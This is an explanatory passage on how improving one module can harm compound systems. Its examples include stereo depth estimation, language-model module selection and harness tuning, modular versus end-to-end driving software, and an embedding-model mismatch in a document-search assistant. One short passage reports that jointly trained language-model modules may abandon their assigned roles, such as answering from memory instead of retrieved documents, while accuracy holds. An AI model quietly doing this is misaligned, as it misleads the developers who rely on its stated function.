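| Cars, Frustum PointNet | 33.6 | 32.8 | 55.5 |
| Pedestrians, Point-RCNN | 34.4 | 27.6 | 55.2 |
| Pedestrians, Frustum PointNet | 43.0 | 43.1 | 62.2 |

Three of the four scores fell. The fourth barely changed, but it fell from 50.5 to 48.3 when the researchers scored the objects' positions as seen from above.

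The formula explains the result for cars. If *C* is 400, an object 10 metres away has a disparity of 40 pixels, and misreading it as 39 puts the object about a quarter of a metre too far away. An object 40 metres away has a disparity of 10, and misreading it as 9 puts it more than 4 metres too far away. Training on distance therefore pushes a model to be accurate about far objects, while training on disparity penalises both mistakes equally. The improved version was more accurate within 20 metres but less accurate beyond that, where most of the cars were, so its upstream error for car detection had probably risen.

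For pedestrians, by contrast, the harm came from the downstream terms. The test counted only pedestrians within 20 metres, where the disparities had improved, but the detectors had also trained on pedestrians farther away, whose outlines were now noisier. This apparently made it harder for the detectors to learn to recognise pedestrians. When the researchers trained them only on nearby pedestrians, the improved version raised the scores from 30.5 to 34.2 and from 44.1 to 46.1.

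Whether the new version was an improvement depended on the test, since it was better at estimating disparity but probably worse at judging the distance of far-off cars. A team could avoid this problem by testing the upstream module on what the detectors need. The last column of the table shows that perfect disparities would have raised every score by a wide margin. Small improvements are riskier, however, because a modest gain in one place can easily come with a larger loss in another.

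### Choosing a language model for each module

Developers of language-model systems face this problem when they choose a model for each module. In *Optimizing Model Selection for Compound AI Systems*, Chen, Davis and colleagues (2025) tested a system with two modules. The first finds a given task in a long table, and the second solves it. A typical task is "What is 48 + (10.9 > 10.11)?", where a true comparison counts as 1. Claude 3.5 Sonnet always found the right task but treated 10.9 as smaller than 10.11. Gemini 1.5 Pro solved every task but often picked the wrong one from the table. The system got 30% of tasks right with the best single model in both modules, and 100% with Claude in the first and Gemini in the second.

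The researchers invented this task, and the models they used date from 2024. Gains on standard tests were smaller, with accuracy rising from 89% to 95% at predicting a program's output and from 21% to 28% on short factual questions.

Chen and colleagues also prove that choosing the best model for each module gives the best system under three conditions:

- The ranking of models for one module is the same whichever models the other modules use.
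- A better model in one module never makes another module perform worse.
- The system never gets worse when a module performs better.

The second condition lets a developer improve one module after another without making the others worse, so all the modules can be at their best at once. The third condition implies that the system is then at its best too. Chen and colleagues concede that real systems do not always meet the conditions. *SCOPE* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) goes further and says that the assumption that a better model always helps rarely holds in practice.

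*The Distracting Effect* (2025) reports that the irrelevant passages a strong search tool returns mislead a language model more than those from a weak one. This is plausible, since a strong tool's mistakes look more like the right answer. The system may still improve overall, because a strong tool also finds the right passage more often.

Chen and colleagues describe a case that conflicts with the first condition. In their debate system, three modules each answer a question and three more discuss the answers. With GPT-4o in every module, all three answers to one question were 8, so the debate modules had no other answer to compare. When GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 and Gemini 1.5 Pro answered the question instead, the three answers were 8, 3 and −18, and the debate modules correctly chose 3. A model that is slightly worse on its own can therefore be the better choice if it makes different mistakes from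 the others. This is Wu and colleagues' compatibility error in a new setting.

Judging every change by the final result can also mislead. In the table task, a developer who starts with GPT-4o mini in both modules gains nothing by changing either one alone, because the other still fails. A developer testing one change at a time would therefore reject Claude for the first module, although the best system needs it there. Chen and colleagues avoided this by using another language model to judge each module's output separately.

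### The module to blame and the module to repair

Yoon and Kim (2026), in *Diagnosis Is Not Prescription*, studied an agent that handles customer requests for an online shop. One module rewrites the request, a second plans, a third (the router) picks a tool, and a fourth writes the reply. Like Nushi and colleagues, they replaced each module's output in turn with a better one, but theirs came from a stronger model. They found that the router contributed most to the agent's failures.

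They then tried to repair it by adding five examples of its mistakes, with corrections, to its prompt. With GPT-4o mini as the agent, the failure score (lower is better) rose from 3.69 to 3.93. It rose more with Qwen3-32b and hardly changed with Llama 4 Scout. The same kind of patch in the rewriting module lowered the score with all three models, although the improvement with GPT-4o mini could be chance.

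Yoon and Kim suggest that later modules had adapted to the router's usual mistakes, much as the braking module had adapted to the 2-metre bias. This is doubtful, because the modules were general-purpose models with fixed prompts, and nobody had trained them on the router's output. When the researchers supplied the right tool choice directly, GPT-4o mini's failure score fell by 2.0, so the rest of the system benefited from correct routing. The five examples all concerned serious mix-ups between tools and may have pushed the router into new mistakes, so the experiment is better evidence that a patch can fail than that a better router does harm.

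*The Decomposition Tax* (Bu, Peng and colleagues, 2026) tested systems that solved mathematics problems in stages, each of which saw only the previous stage's output. In one design, a middle stage condensed the problem into a list of quantities and lost information that later stages needed. Letting that stage also see the original problem made results worse for all seven models on one set of problems, by 0.5 to 7 percentage points, and for three of the seven on another. Letting the next stage see the original problem worked much better, raising accuracy by 23.5 points with Gemma 3 12B. The middle stage still condensed the problem when it could see the original, which explains why the change didn't help, but not why it did slight harm.

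Bu and colleagues also tested a rule for predicting, from the instructions alone, which stage would suffer from lost information. They fixed their predictions before running the test, and the rule failed. They now recommend measuring one stage at a time.

### Systems tuned around one model

A closer parallel to the bias of 2 metres appears when developers tune a system around a particular model's weaknesses. The prompts, tools and control code that surround a model are often called its harness. In *Co-Evolving Harnesses and Models*, Yu, Bi and colleagues (2026) used an automatic search to improve the harness around a small model, Qwen3-Coder, on seven business tasks. The model's average success rate rose from 29.2% to 78.0%.

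They then tried to improve the model by training it on successful runs by a stronger model, Gemini 3.1 Pro. In the original harness, this raised success from 29.2% to 35.5%. In the tuned harness, it lowered success from 78.0% to 63.1%, and performance fell on all seven tasks. The retrained model had copied Gemini's way of planning but couldn't carry out the plans, and the tuned harness no longer suited it. In one payroll audit, it worked out the right answer but kept rechecking it and never submitted it.

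The experiment does not show whether the harm would remain after the harness was tuned again, which Wu and colleagues' definition requires. Gemini reached 93.6% in the harness tuned for Qwen, so a large enough gain in ability can outweigh a poor fit. *HarnessNet* (2026) found that harnesses tuned with one small model worked about as well with two others, one from a different family.

Stronger models may be less sensitive to conflicts between components. *More Is Not Always Better* (2026) tested agents with up to five added components, such as memory and planning. With an 8-billion-parameter model, the best smaller set beat the full set by 32%. The gap was 19% with a 70-billion-parameter model and close to zero with Claude Haiku 4.5.

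### Retraining, joint training and testing the whole

One remedy is to retrain the downstream modules after every upstream change. Mu, Shen and Shu (2026), in *Your Policy Is Secretly a Harness*, explain when this works by writing an agent's result as

result = ceiling − mismatch

The ceiling is the best result any model could get with a given harness, and the mismatch is what the current model loses by using that harness badly. Retraining can reduce only the mismatch. The researchers moved a small model trained on web tasks between six harnesses and retrained it after nine moves that had lowered its results. In seven of these moves, the new harness had a higher ceiling than the old one, and the retrained system did better than the original. The other two moves were to harnesses with a lower ceiling and brought no gain. Testing a system right after a change can therefore lead developers to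 reject a change that would improve results after retraining.

Even a change that looks trivial can cause a large mismatch. When Mu and colleagues reversed the order of the fields in the model's input without changing their contents, the model's success rate fell from 85.0% to 19.2%.

Retraining takes a lot of work when a module has many dependents, and Wu and colleagues note that some have thousands. *Training Agents to Evolve with Their Harness* (2026) proposes training a model on many variants of its harness, so that it relies less on any one version. Yu and colleagues found a gentler way to train their model, in which the stronger model rewrites only the step where the weaker one went wrong. The trained model still fit the tuned harness, but success rose by only 1.7 points.

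Joint training, which adjusts all the modules together to improve the final result, can remove conflicts that separate training leaves in place. But Wu and colleagues list practical obstacles, such as incompatible software, training data kept in different places and modules that teams update on different schedules. In language-model systems, the usual training method also can't pass a correction backwards through text or a call to an outside tool. *Optimas* (2025) works around this by giving each module its own score, designed to rise when the whole system improves.

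Joint training can also lead modules to abandon their roles. *Do Modules Stay in Their Lane?* (2026) reports that this may happen when modules are rewarded only for the final answer, even as accuracy holds steady or rises. For example, a module meant to answer from retrieved documents might answer from memory instead. The team would notice only when the answers failed to reflect a change in the documents.

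Testing the whole system before release can catch harm from any of these causes, but thorough testing is expensive. Huang and colleagues estimate that testing one combination of models on 500 queries costs around $12. Six modules with ten candidate models each allow a million combinations, so testing them all would cost $12 million. Their method saves money by dropping a poor combination after a few queries. Detecting small changes also takes many test problems. Bu and colleagues estimate that 200 problems can reveal a difference of about 5.5 percentage points. Because the uncertainty shrinks with the square root of the number of problems, detecting a difference of 1 point would take about 6,000.

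Some of these remedies are unavailable when the upstream module is a provider's hosted model. The customer normally can't train that model jointly with its own modules, and the provider has other customers whose systems need different things. The customer can still retrain its downstream modules and test the whole system, but to do this before switching to a new model, it needs access to that model while the old one is still running. The provider can't run the test because it doesn't have the rest of the customer's system.

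In the online shop, the hosted model receives passages from the search index. If a better index returns more distracting passages, the shop can't retrain the model and has to change the prompts or the index. *ADOPT* (2025) describes a way to tune all of a system's prompts together without changing the models, and reports better results on five datasets. The shop would still have to retest all the prompts whenever the provider changed its model.

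## Driving software built in modules compared with driving software trained as a whole

After the Tempe crash, Uber repaired its software and kept perception, prediction and planning as separate modules. Other companies have since merged such modules into one network or trained them together, partly to stop information from getting lost between them.

### From sensors to steering

The modular chain handles each moment of driving in five steps. Detection finds the objects in the latest camera images and laser readings and gives each one a label, a size and a position. Tracking matches these objects to those from a moment earlier to calculate their speeds. Together, these two steps do the work of the perception module in the Uber and Cruise cars. Prediction and planning follow, as in those cars, and control turns the chosen path into steering and braking. Engineers build each step separately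 and decide what it passes on, which for a nearby cyclist might be a dozen numbers.

An end-to-end network takes in raw sensor data and puts out a steering command and an acceleration. To train it, developers run it on recordings of people driving, compare its commands with what the driver did, and calculate how a small change in each parameter would have reduced the difference. Then they adjust all the parameters slightly and repeat with more recordings. In Tesla's version, according to Teslarati's *Tesla VP explains why end-to-end AI is the future of self-driving*, these corrections flow from the controls back to the sensor inputs. The early layers of the network therefore learn to pick out whatever helps the last layers drive. Dean Pomerleau described an early network of this kind, ALVINN, in 1989.

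UniAD, a 2023 research system, combined the two designs. It has modules for detection, tracking, mapping, prediction and planning, but they pass each other queries, which are lists of numbers that take on their meaning during training. Engineers can still turn a query into something readable, such as an object's outline or its predicted path. *End-To-End Planning of Autonomous Driving in Industry and Academia* (2024) explains that UniAD's developers trained its modules jointly, so that the earlier ones serve the final plan. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026), a survey of the field, describes this as a turning point. A detector trained alone is penalized equally for missing a car parked behind a fence and missing one in the lane ahead, but if developers train it to improve the plan, the car in the lane matters far more.

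UniAD's developers tested it only in open loop, comparing its plans with recorded drives. The plans never controlled a car, so a small steering error could not push the car off course and cause a bigger one. In a closed-loop test, the car follows its own plan and the traffic reacts. The robotaxi company Waymo uses closed-loop simulation for this reason, and its *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) likens an open-loop test to stepping into a video replay.

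"End-to-end" describes how developers train a system, and a system trained that way may still have modules. Yoshida reports in *Has Waymo Gone End-to-End AI?* that some engineers call designs like UniAD's "modular end-to-end" and a single undivided network "monolithic".

### How much data each design needs

The best-known mathematical argument for modules comes from Mobileye, an Israeli company that supplies driving systems to carmakers. *On the Sample Complexity of End-to-end Training vs. Semantic Abstraction Training* (Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua, 2016) bases the argument on how rarely a car may fail. If *ε* is the highest acceptable chance of failure per test example, a system that fails twice as often will go through 1/(2*ε*) examples, on average, before its first failure. A tester with far fewer examples will probably see no failures, and so cannot tell this system from an acceptable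 one. Testing an end-to-end system therefore takes on the order of 1/*ε* examples, and Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua expect training to take far more.

With modules, they argue, a dangerous failure often requires several events at once. The car hits another vehicle only if that vehicle is in a dangerous position, the camera system misses it and the radar system misses it too. If *p*₁ to *p*ₜ are the separate chances of *t* such events, then

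*P*(failure) ≤ *c*ᵗ × *p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₜ

where *c* limits how far the events may depend on each other. Each event may be at most *c* times as likely when the earlier ones have happened as it is in general. For three events with a chance of one in a million each, and *c* = 1.1, the limit is about 1.3 × 10⁻¹⁸. By the paper's formulas, about 16 million examples in which none of the three events occurred would establish this with 95% confidence. Testing for the combined failure directly would take on the order of 10¹⁸ examples.

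The saving depends on *c*. If *c* were 1,000, the limit would rise to 10⁻⁹, almost a billion times higher. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua think a low value is reasonable because a vehicle straight ahead is close and easy to see, while odd vehicles are more often at the side of the road. The Cruise taxi is a counterexample, since its tracking failed when the woman was closest. Fog can also degrade several sensors at once. Measuring *c* also takes a lot of data. If the camera system misses one vehicle in a million, testers need a million vehicles to find one miss and check whether the radar missed that vehicle too.

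The argument then moves from single modules to the whole car. Provided that all the modules work at least half the time,

*P*(system fails) ≤ 2 × (sum of the modules' failure chances) + *P*(system fails although every module works)

The last term covers every mismatch between modules as well as bad luck, such as a tyre bursting, but Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua treat it only as bad luck and assume that it is close to zero. Uber's rule for discarding an object's history is arguably one such mismatch, because prediction was working as its engineers had designed it. Measuring the last term requires driving the assembled system, which again takes on the order of 1/*ε* examples. The argument therefore gives a good reason to think that developers can check redundant modules with fewer examples, but it relies on the assumption that failures between modules almost never happen.

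Later theory on language models partly supports the idea that checking intermediate steps saves data. *Sample Complexity of Autoregressive Reasoning* (2026) compares a learner that sees every step of a chain of reasoning with one that sees only the final answer. For a broad class of problems, the first learner needs no more examples for a long chain than for a short one, while the second may need more as the chain grows, but at most in proportion to its length. *A Theory of Learning with Autoregressive Chain of Thought* (2025) gives an exception, a problem in which the final answer is the same whatever rule governs the steps, so a learner needs many examples to learn the steps but none to learn the answer. These results concern the number of steps, whereas Mobileye's argument concerns very low failure rates, and nobody has shown how closely driving resembles either model.

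Mobileye still builds its driving software in layers. *Compound AI* (2025) describes how the company refines perception, planning and actuation independently, and uses several kinds of sensor and overlapping algorithms so that one can make up for another's mistakes. Mobileye does use end-to-end learning for some functions. In an undated slide deck, *Navigating The Path to Autonomous Mobility*, Mobileye's Shashua and Shalev-Schwartz dispute that unsupervised data alone can make failures rare enough. Schwiger reported in *Mobileye Develops a “Social Intelligence” Layer for Autonomous Driving Systems* (January 2026) that the company was adding a layer for slower reasoning about context above the one that makes immediate safety decisions.

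### The case for training the whole

Tesla used to build its software in modules too. Ashok Elluswamy, who leads its AI team, concedes that the modules were much easier to debug, but his *A Peek into Tesla's Autonomous Future* (2025) gives several reasons for abandoning them. One is that nobody can write down what people want from a driver. In one of his videos, a Tesla on a two-way road drives around a large puddle through the oncoming lane, which is clear for a long way ahead. A programmer would have to assign one penalty to splashing through a puddle and another to entering the wrong lane, and do the same for thousands of similar choices. In other clips, a car waits for the last of a group of chickens to cross, and another backs up and steers around some geese that are staying put.

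These examples are evidence against handwritten rules more than against modules, because a company such as Mobileye could train a separate planning module on human driving, and that module might also learn about puddles.

Elluswamy (2026), in *Building Foundational Models for Robotics at Tesla*, calls the interface between perception and planning "very ill-defined" and says that it can lose critical information. For example, perception may be unsure whether a shape is a cyclist or a signpost, and planning needs that uncertainty to decide to slow down a little. Engineers can pass on probabilities, but Elluswamy doubts that this works well in practice. The constantly changing label in the Tempe crash supports his view. A network trained as a whole can carry uncertainty forward in whatever form helps the final decision, though nothing guarantees that it will.

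He also shows a clip in which a car ahead of a Tesla loses its grip on a wet road, slides away from the Tesla's path, hits a barrier and bounces back. The Tesla starts braking firmly, at roughly 4 m/s², while the other car is still moving away. A chain of modules that predicted only the other car's immediate path would have had no reason to brake yet. However, Tesla chose this clip, and a good prediction module might also recognise a skid.

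A driving network trained end to end could easily learn false connections because it takes in so much data. Elluswamy estimates that half a minute of video and other input comes to about two billion tokens (small units of data), which the network has to reduce to two, for steering and acceleration. It could learn, for example, to brake because branches are moving in the wind. Tesla relies on its customers' cars to supply enough unusual situations to rule out such connections. Waymo and Mobileye have far fewer cars of their own to collect this kind of video, which may be one reason Tesla finds end-to-end training more attractive.

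The British company Wayve makes a similar case. Its head of AI told Reuters that written safety logic "becomes brittle" in situations its programmers did not foresee, as Claims Journal's *Wayve Courts Automakers With AI Driving System That Learns Like Humans* (2026) reports. Wayve also says it has tested its system in hundreds of cities without first mapping the roads or writing code for local habits. In Sequoia Capital's *How End-to-End Learning Created Autonomous Driving 2.0*, Wayve's chief executive, Alex Kendall, acknowledges that older systems also use deep learning. He objects to the interfaces that engineers still design by hand between the learned parts.

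### The designs have converged

Waymo now trains its driving model end to end, though it is often held up as the opposite of Tesla. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes three large modules. A fast-reacting sensor fusion encoder combines camera, lidar and radar data. A vision-language model, which Waymo trained using Google's Gemini, interprets unusual scenes. For example, if a vehicle is on fire ahead, this model can prompt the car to turn around even if the lane beside the fire is clear. A decoder uses the output of both to predict what other road users will do and propose paths for the car.

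Like UniAD, Waymo passes learned lists of numbers between these modules. It also passes a readable list of objects and a map of the road. During training, corrections pass from the decoder back to both of the other modules. Waymo's engineers used to have separate models for pedestrians, cars and green lights, which the company now calls "modular spaghetti".

Waymo has also built EMMA, a research model that goes directly from camera images to a planned path. According to Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla’s self-driving systems are more similar than people think*, EMMA handled complicated scenes well but estimated distances poorly and needed too much computing power. Waymo's co-chief executive told the newsletter that such a design is easy to start with but "wildly inadequate" for safe driving at scale. In *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026), Axios reports the same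 view from another Waymo executive and points out that high safety standards favour the company with the longest record. Neither the Axios report nor Waymo's own posts give figures comparing the two approaches.

Tesla has moved less, but its network also produces readable outputs that engineers use for debugging, including vehicles, traffic lights, road edges, a three-dimensional model of the scene and explanations in words. Nvidia, which supplies chips and driving models to carmakers, combines the modular and whole-trained approaches more openly. Its Alpamayo 2 Super, announced in August 2026, has 34 billion parameters and can explain its decisions in words. Developers shrink it to about 2 billion parameters to run in a car. 日経ビジネス電子版 Special's *E2E自動運転サミット2026 イベントリポート* (2026), a Japanese report on an industry conference, explains that a conventional modular system runs alongside the model.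 Each proposes a path, and an arbitration layer chooses between them.

| Company | Training | Readable outputs | Check on the chosen path |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | a few large modules together | objects, their attributes, road layout | separate validation layer |
| Tesla | one network as a whole | objects, traffic lights, 3D scene, explanations | two computers that compare results |
| Wayve | one network as a whole | map of safe paths | safety subsystem, with few public details |
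| Nvidia | a reasoning model, beside a modular system | explanations | arbitration between two paths |
| Mobileye | separate layers, some end-to-end learning | output of each layer | fixed safety rules |

Understanding AI suggests that both camps may be exaggerating their remaining differences. Without its sensor fusion encoder, Waymo's model would look much like Tesla's or Wayve's, and claims of a radically new approach appeal to Tesla's and Wayve's investors. The camps now disagree mostly about how much readable structure to keep inside a jointly trained system and how much checking to add around it.

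### What engineers can prove about the parts

In principle, modules let engineers use assume-guarantee reasoning to show that a whole system works without testing every situation it might meet. If module A always delivers a property *P*, and module B achieves a result *Q* whenever it receives *P*, then A and B together always achieve *Q*.

Suppose a car is travelling at 20 metres a second. The perception team promises to report any stationary object in the lane while it is still at least 50 metres away. The braking team promises to stop the car before the object whenever it gets such a report. Allowing half a second to react and braking at 7 m/s², the car needs

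20 × 0.5 + 20² / (2 × 7) ≈ 39 metres

so the braking team can keep its promise with 11 metres to spare. If the perception team keeps its promise too, the car never hits a stationary object in its lane, and the teams have established this without a single joint test. (A real proof also has to deal with promises that depend on each other. Perception may work only below a certain speed, and the planner may hold that speed only if perception is working. Engineers then have to prove that neither promise can be the first to break.)

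Engineers can use physics to prove that, on a given road surface, the car will brake in time if the perception module reports an object in time. They can't prove that perception will do so, because "object in the lane" is as hard to specify as "pedestrian". They can only measure how often it reports labelled test objects in time. This measurement is still useful because, if the braking proof holds, the chance of hitting an object is at most the chance that perception fails to report it in time. But the overall safety guarantee is now an estimate, which is valid only if the test objects resemble those on the road, and estimating the rate of very rare failures takes a huge number of examples.

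Joint training makes the interface between modules harder to test. As Understanding AI points out, Waymo's engineers can check the sensor fusion encoder's list of objects against what was in a scene. But the decoder also receives learned numbers that have no stated meaning, so checking the list tests only part of the decoder's input. In a monolithic network, engineers can specify only how the car as a whole should behave.

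Proofs about ordinary software are possible when the property to be proved is exact. In October 2026, Anthropic announced in *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* that its model Claude had written proofs for 123 open-source libraries. According to РБК-Украина's *Скрытые ошибки в ПО*, a Ukrainian news report on the project, Claude turned existing tests, which run a program on large numbers of inputs, into mathematical specifications. It then proved that 239 entry points in the libraries would not crash under stated conditions, and an independent program called Rocq checked the proofs. One of the bugs found was in an image decoder, and ordinary tests had missed it because triggering it took about 64 megabytes of input.

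The requirement that a program never write outside its own memory means the same thing for an image decoder as for a spreadsheet, and a proof can cover every input up to a set size. But the proofs cover only single-threaded programs in a simulated Linux environment. A carmaker could use such a proof to show that the software that unpacks camera images will not crash, but not that the next module will recognise the pedestrian in them. In a *Cyber Defence* article on companies that want to verify software with AI, Metz points out that someone has to write the specification before an AI system can prove anything.

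Another set of Anthropic's experiments suggests how much it helps to state a rule explicitly. Researchers asked Claude Mythos 5 to rediscover 21 known bugs in which a program broke a rule it was supposed to follow. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws* (2026) reports that when the model reasoned through informal proofs, it found all 21 if the researchers supplied the rule, and eight if it had to work out the rule from the code. With a method closer to ordinary code review, it found 20 with the rule and 11 without. A newer model, Mythos 5.2, found 15 by code review without the rules, so models are getting better at inferring what programmers intended. But the code in those programs contains strong clues to the rule, while the parameters of a perception network contain no comparable statement of what a pedestrian is.

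### Independent checks, faults and repairs

Because nobody can fully specify perception, several companies put a check after the learned planner. Mobileye's Responsibility-Sensitive Safety rules include a minimum distance to the car in front, calculated from both cars' speeds, a reaction time and how hard each car can brake. An engineer can read such a rule, prove things about it and keep it unchanged while retraining everything else. The rule works equally well after a modular planner or an end-to-end network, so a company can get this benefit without building all its driving software in modules.

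A check of this kind depends on the perception system's output, so it cannot apply the distance rule to a cyclist the system fails to detect. Waymo describes its validation layer as independent and says that it tests every proposed path against physical limits and traffic law. But Waymo also says that the decoder that proposes the paths produces signals for validating them, and that the layer itself uses AI. An error early in the shared model could therefore cause errors in both the planner and the check. Volvo's emergency braking, which Uber switched off, was a more independent safeguard because it had its own radar.

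Tesla's cross-check has a similar limit. Each car has two computers with separate power supplies, and each runs a copy of the neural networks. If one computer fails, the other can drive. But if the networks have learned something false, both copies will agree on the wrong action, so the cross-check doesn't protect against this common-cause failure in the software.

Strict rules can also block good driving. Elluswamy's Tesla would have had to drive through the puddle if a rule had barred it from entering the oncoming lane. Limits based on braking distance have few exceptions, so they suit an automatic veto. But many traffic rules need judgement, which may be why Waymo has put AI into its validation layer.

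After an accident, modules make it easier to find the fault, as they did for the investigators in Tempe and San Francisco. Elluswamy responds that engineers can inspect an end-to-end network's extra outputs. If a Tesla parks too close to a white car, they can check whether its three-dimensional model of the scene misjudged the gap. This works if the model is wrong, but if the model is right and the car still parks badly, engineers learn less than they would from a chain of modules, because the network produces the scene model and the steering side by side, and the steering need not depend on the scene model. Nissan's technology chief told Reuters that Wayve's system, which Nissan plans to use in a van in Japan, was the most advanced but that it was "difficult to peer into it and see how it makes decisions".

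Fixing one fault can cause others in either design. Engineers can replace one module and leave the others alone, but improving a module can make the whole system worse. To fix an end-to-end network, they add examples of the failure to the training data and retrain, which may change the car's behaviour in any situation. Elluswamy thinks this problem belongs to modular systems, because a large network can learn from all the examples at once. He gives no figures for this, and Tesla still tests for such side effects by replaying old failures in a simulator. For example, it replays a case in which a car came too close to a person walking a dog at night, to check that the new version gives more room. Modular systems need the same tests of the whole car.

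### Head-to-head results and crash rates

*UniTeD* (2026) comes fairly close to a fair comparison, in which only the architecture would change. It used the same type of planner in two systems, one with separate perception and planning and one that learned both together. The joint system scored 2.8 points higher on PDMS, a 100-point scale for short planned drives that rewards progress and comfort and penalises collisions and leaving the road. Changing the perception method as well added another 0.7 points. The paper attributes the larger gain to the separate system losing information between its stages and accumulating errors.

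This is decent evidence for joint training but weak evidence for removing the modules' readable outputs, since the winning system still produces perception results. The researchers also compared their design with a baseline they had built. An average over short drives provides little information about the failures that matter most for safety, which happen once in ten million miles.

Crash records include such failures, but they also reflect differences other than architecture. Waymo reports less than a tenth as many crashes with serious injuries as human drivers have. Elluswamy reports that driving with Tesla's software is twice as safe as driving a Tesla by hand, over more than 10 billion miles. Comparing these figures doesn't isolate the effect of architecture. Waymo's cars have lidar, radar and detailed maps, and nobody sits at the wheel. Most of Tesla's miles come from customers' camera-only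 cars, whose drivers can step in before a crash and decide when to turn the system on. The companies also compare themselves with different groups of drivers, and Waymo's figure counts only serious injuries. Both companies now train end to end, so even a perfect comparison of the two would not test a modular chain against a network trained as a whole.

To isolate the architecture's effect on safety, a company would have to put both designs in identical cars and randomly assign them to the same roads. If one design had a serious crash every 10 million miles and the other every 20 million, each would need to drive roughly 450 million miles for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. That is about twice the distance Waymo had driven without a human driver by August 2026. Siddartha Khastgir, who studies autonomous vehicle safety at the University of Warwick, expects end-to-end systems to be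 quicker to develop, but told Reuters he would not call either technology safer.

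## A document-search assistant that gave wrong answers while every check passed

An assistant that answers questions from a company's documents can give wrong answers for days before anyone notices. *Compound AI System Reliability* (Paul and Nandy, 2026) describes a case that lasted nine days. A scheduled job rebuilt the assistant's search index with a new model, while the module that handled users' questions kept using the old one. Both models worked, and nothing raised an error.

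### How the search works

As Chen and colleagues explain in their survey, software first cuts the documents into short passages. An embedding model then turns each passage into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and an index stores the vectors. When a user asks a question, an embedding model turns it into a vector too. The index finds the passages whose vectors are closest to the question's vector and sends them to the language model.

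The usual measure of closeness is cosine similarity. For two vectors *a* and *b*,

cosine similarity = (*a*₁*b*₁ + *a*₂*b*₂ + … + *a*ₙ*b*ₙ) / (length of *a* × length of *b*)

The result is 1 if the vectors point in the same direction, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they point in opposite directions. Dividing by the lengths makes the result depend only on direction. The index normally returns a fixed number of passages, however low their scores are.

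Real vectors often have more than a thousand numbers, but two are enough to show why passages and questions need the same model. Suppose that models A and B encode two passages and a question about refunds as follows:

| Text | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Passage on refunds | (1, 0) | (0, −1) |
| Passage on delivery | (0, 1) | (1, 0) |
| Question about refunds | (0.96, 0.28) | (0.28, −0.96) |

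Every vector here has length 1, so the similarity is the sum of the products. If model A encodes both the question and the passages, the question scores 0.96 × 1 + 0.28 × 0 = 0.96 against the refund passage and 0.28 against the delivery passage. Using model B for both gives the same scores. But if B encodes the passages and A encodes the question, the refund passage scores 0.96 × 0 + 0.28 × (−1) = −0.28 and the delivery passage scores 0.96. The search now ranks the wrong passage first, with the same score the right one had before.

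Model B's vectors are model A's vectors rotated a quarter turn clockwise. *When Embedding Models Meet* (Maystre, Ortega Gonzalez and colleagues, 2025) explains why separately trained models can differ in this way. Training usually depends only on the distances or dot products between a model's vectors, which stay the same if all the vectors rotate together. Training therefore favors no particular orientation, and two models that are equally good at search can end up with different ones.

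Maystre and colleagues tested every combination of seven text models on three search tasks, using one model to encode the documents and one to encode the questions. Search failed almost completely when the two models differed. They then encoded 10,000 documents with both models, calculated the rotation that best aligned the two sets of vectors, and applied it to the question vectors, which made search across models work.

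*Drift-Adapter* (Vejendla, 2025) reports a milder loss. With mismatched models, the search kept between 59% and 72% of its recall, the share of the right passages it finds. Those text tests used a single pair of models, whereas Maystre and colleagues tested 42 mismatched combinations, so it is safer to expect near-total failure.

### Nine days of fluent answers

In the incident Paul and Nandy report, the re-indexing job switched from OpenAI's text-embedding-ada-002 to its newer text-embedding-3-small, while the question encoder stayed on ada-002. The average similarity between questions and the passages returned for them fell from 0.78 to 0.41, but the index still returned its usual number of passages. The language model wrote fluent answers from irrelevant documents until a user complained.

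A check of the data format would have missed the swap because both models produce 1,536 numbers per text, as shown in a comparison by Pinecone, a company that sells vector databases. On its product page *text-embedding-3-small*, the hosting company Vercel tells customers that because the sizes match, "existing vector indexes work without rebuilding". This is wrong if the documents still have their ada-002 vectors. A reply in the OpenAI developer forum thread *Is retraining for documents required, if change to latest embedding models?* correctly advises encoding all the documents again.

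This was a mismatch in the interface contract. The format required 1,536 numbers, but both sides also had to use the same model, and that requirement was unwritten. The team could have stored the model's name with the index and had the software reject questions encoded by any other model. It could also have run regression tests after each rebuild, using questions with known correct passages. Either check would probably have caught the error before the first user did.

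However, the reported average of 0.41 is puzzling, because it would usually suggest two models similar enough for the search to keep working. In *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025) compared the vectors that different models gave to the same text. For most pairs of models, the average similarity was within 0.04 of zero, and searching for the matching text was no better than guessing. Among three models that shared the BERT design, the averages were between 0.38 and 0.68, and the matching text came first almost every time.

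The score might also have fallen for a harmless reason. In *Why are similarity scores lower with text-embedding-3-small?*, another thread on OpenAI's forum, a developer's three pairs of texts scored between 0.77 and 0.79 with ada-002, and between 0.20 and 0.25 when 3-small encoded both sides. Someone replied that 0.4 was a good minimum score for the newer model. So an average of 0.41 could occur even after a correct switch. Paul and Nandy give too few details of this incident to explain the number, but the experiments by Maystre and colleagues leave little doubt that such a mix-up can ruin a search.

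### Changing the model safely

A team may have to replace an embedding model it is happy with because the provider shuts it down. *When the Bill Falls* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard procedure. The team encodes every document with the new model, builds a second index, tests it, and then moves users over. The old index and the old question encoder stay in use together until the switch. Encoding hundreds of millions of documents takes days on AI chips, and keeping two indexes doubles the storage needed.

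One shortcut is an adapter, a formula that converts the new model's question vectors into the old model's space so that the old index can stay. The rotation that Maystre and colleagues calculated is one example. Vejendla reports that adapters recovered 95% to 99% of the new model's recall on text. Zhao and colleagues object that a team should compare an adapter with the old model, which it could keep using. In one upgrade they tested, recall was 0.8335 with the old model and 0.8805 with the new one. An adapter therefore needed 94.7% of the new model's recall to match the old model, but the best of five types reached only 64%. Among the model pairs on which they tested adapters, an adapter beat the old model in only one, and by a negligible margin.

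Another method re-encodes documents as users need them. The old index picks a few dozen candidates for each question, and the new model encodes any it has not yet encoded, then reranks them all. In the same upgrade, this came within 0.0023 of the new model's recall after encoding about a quarter of the documents. The team still has to encode the rest before it can retire the old index, so the method spreads out the work without reducing it. It also requires running both question encoders side by side, each with its own vectors, which adds another way for a careless update to pair an encoder with the wrong vectors.

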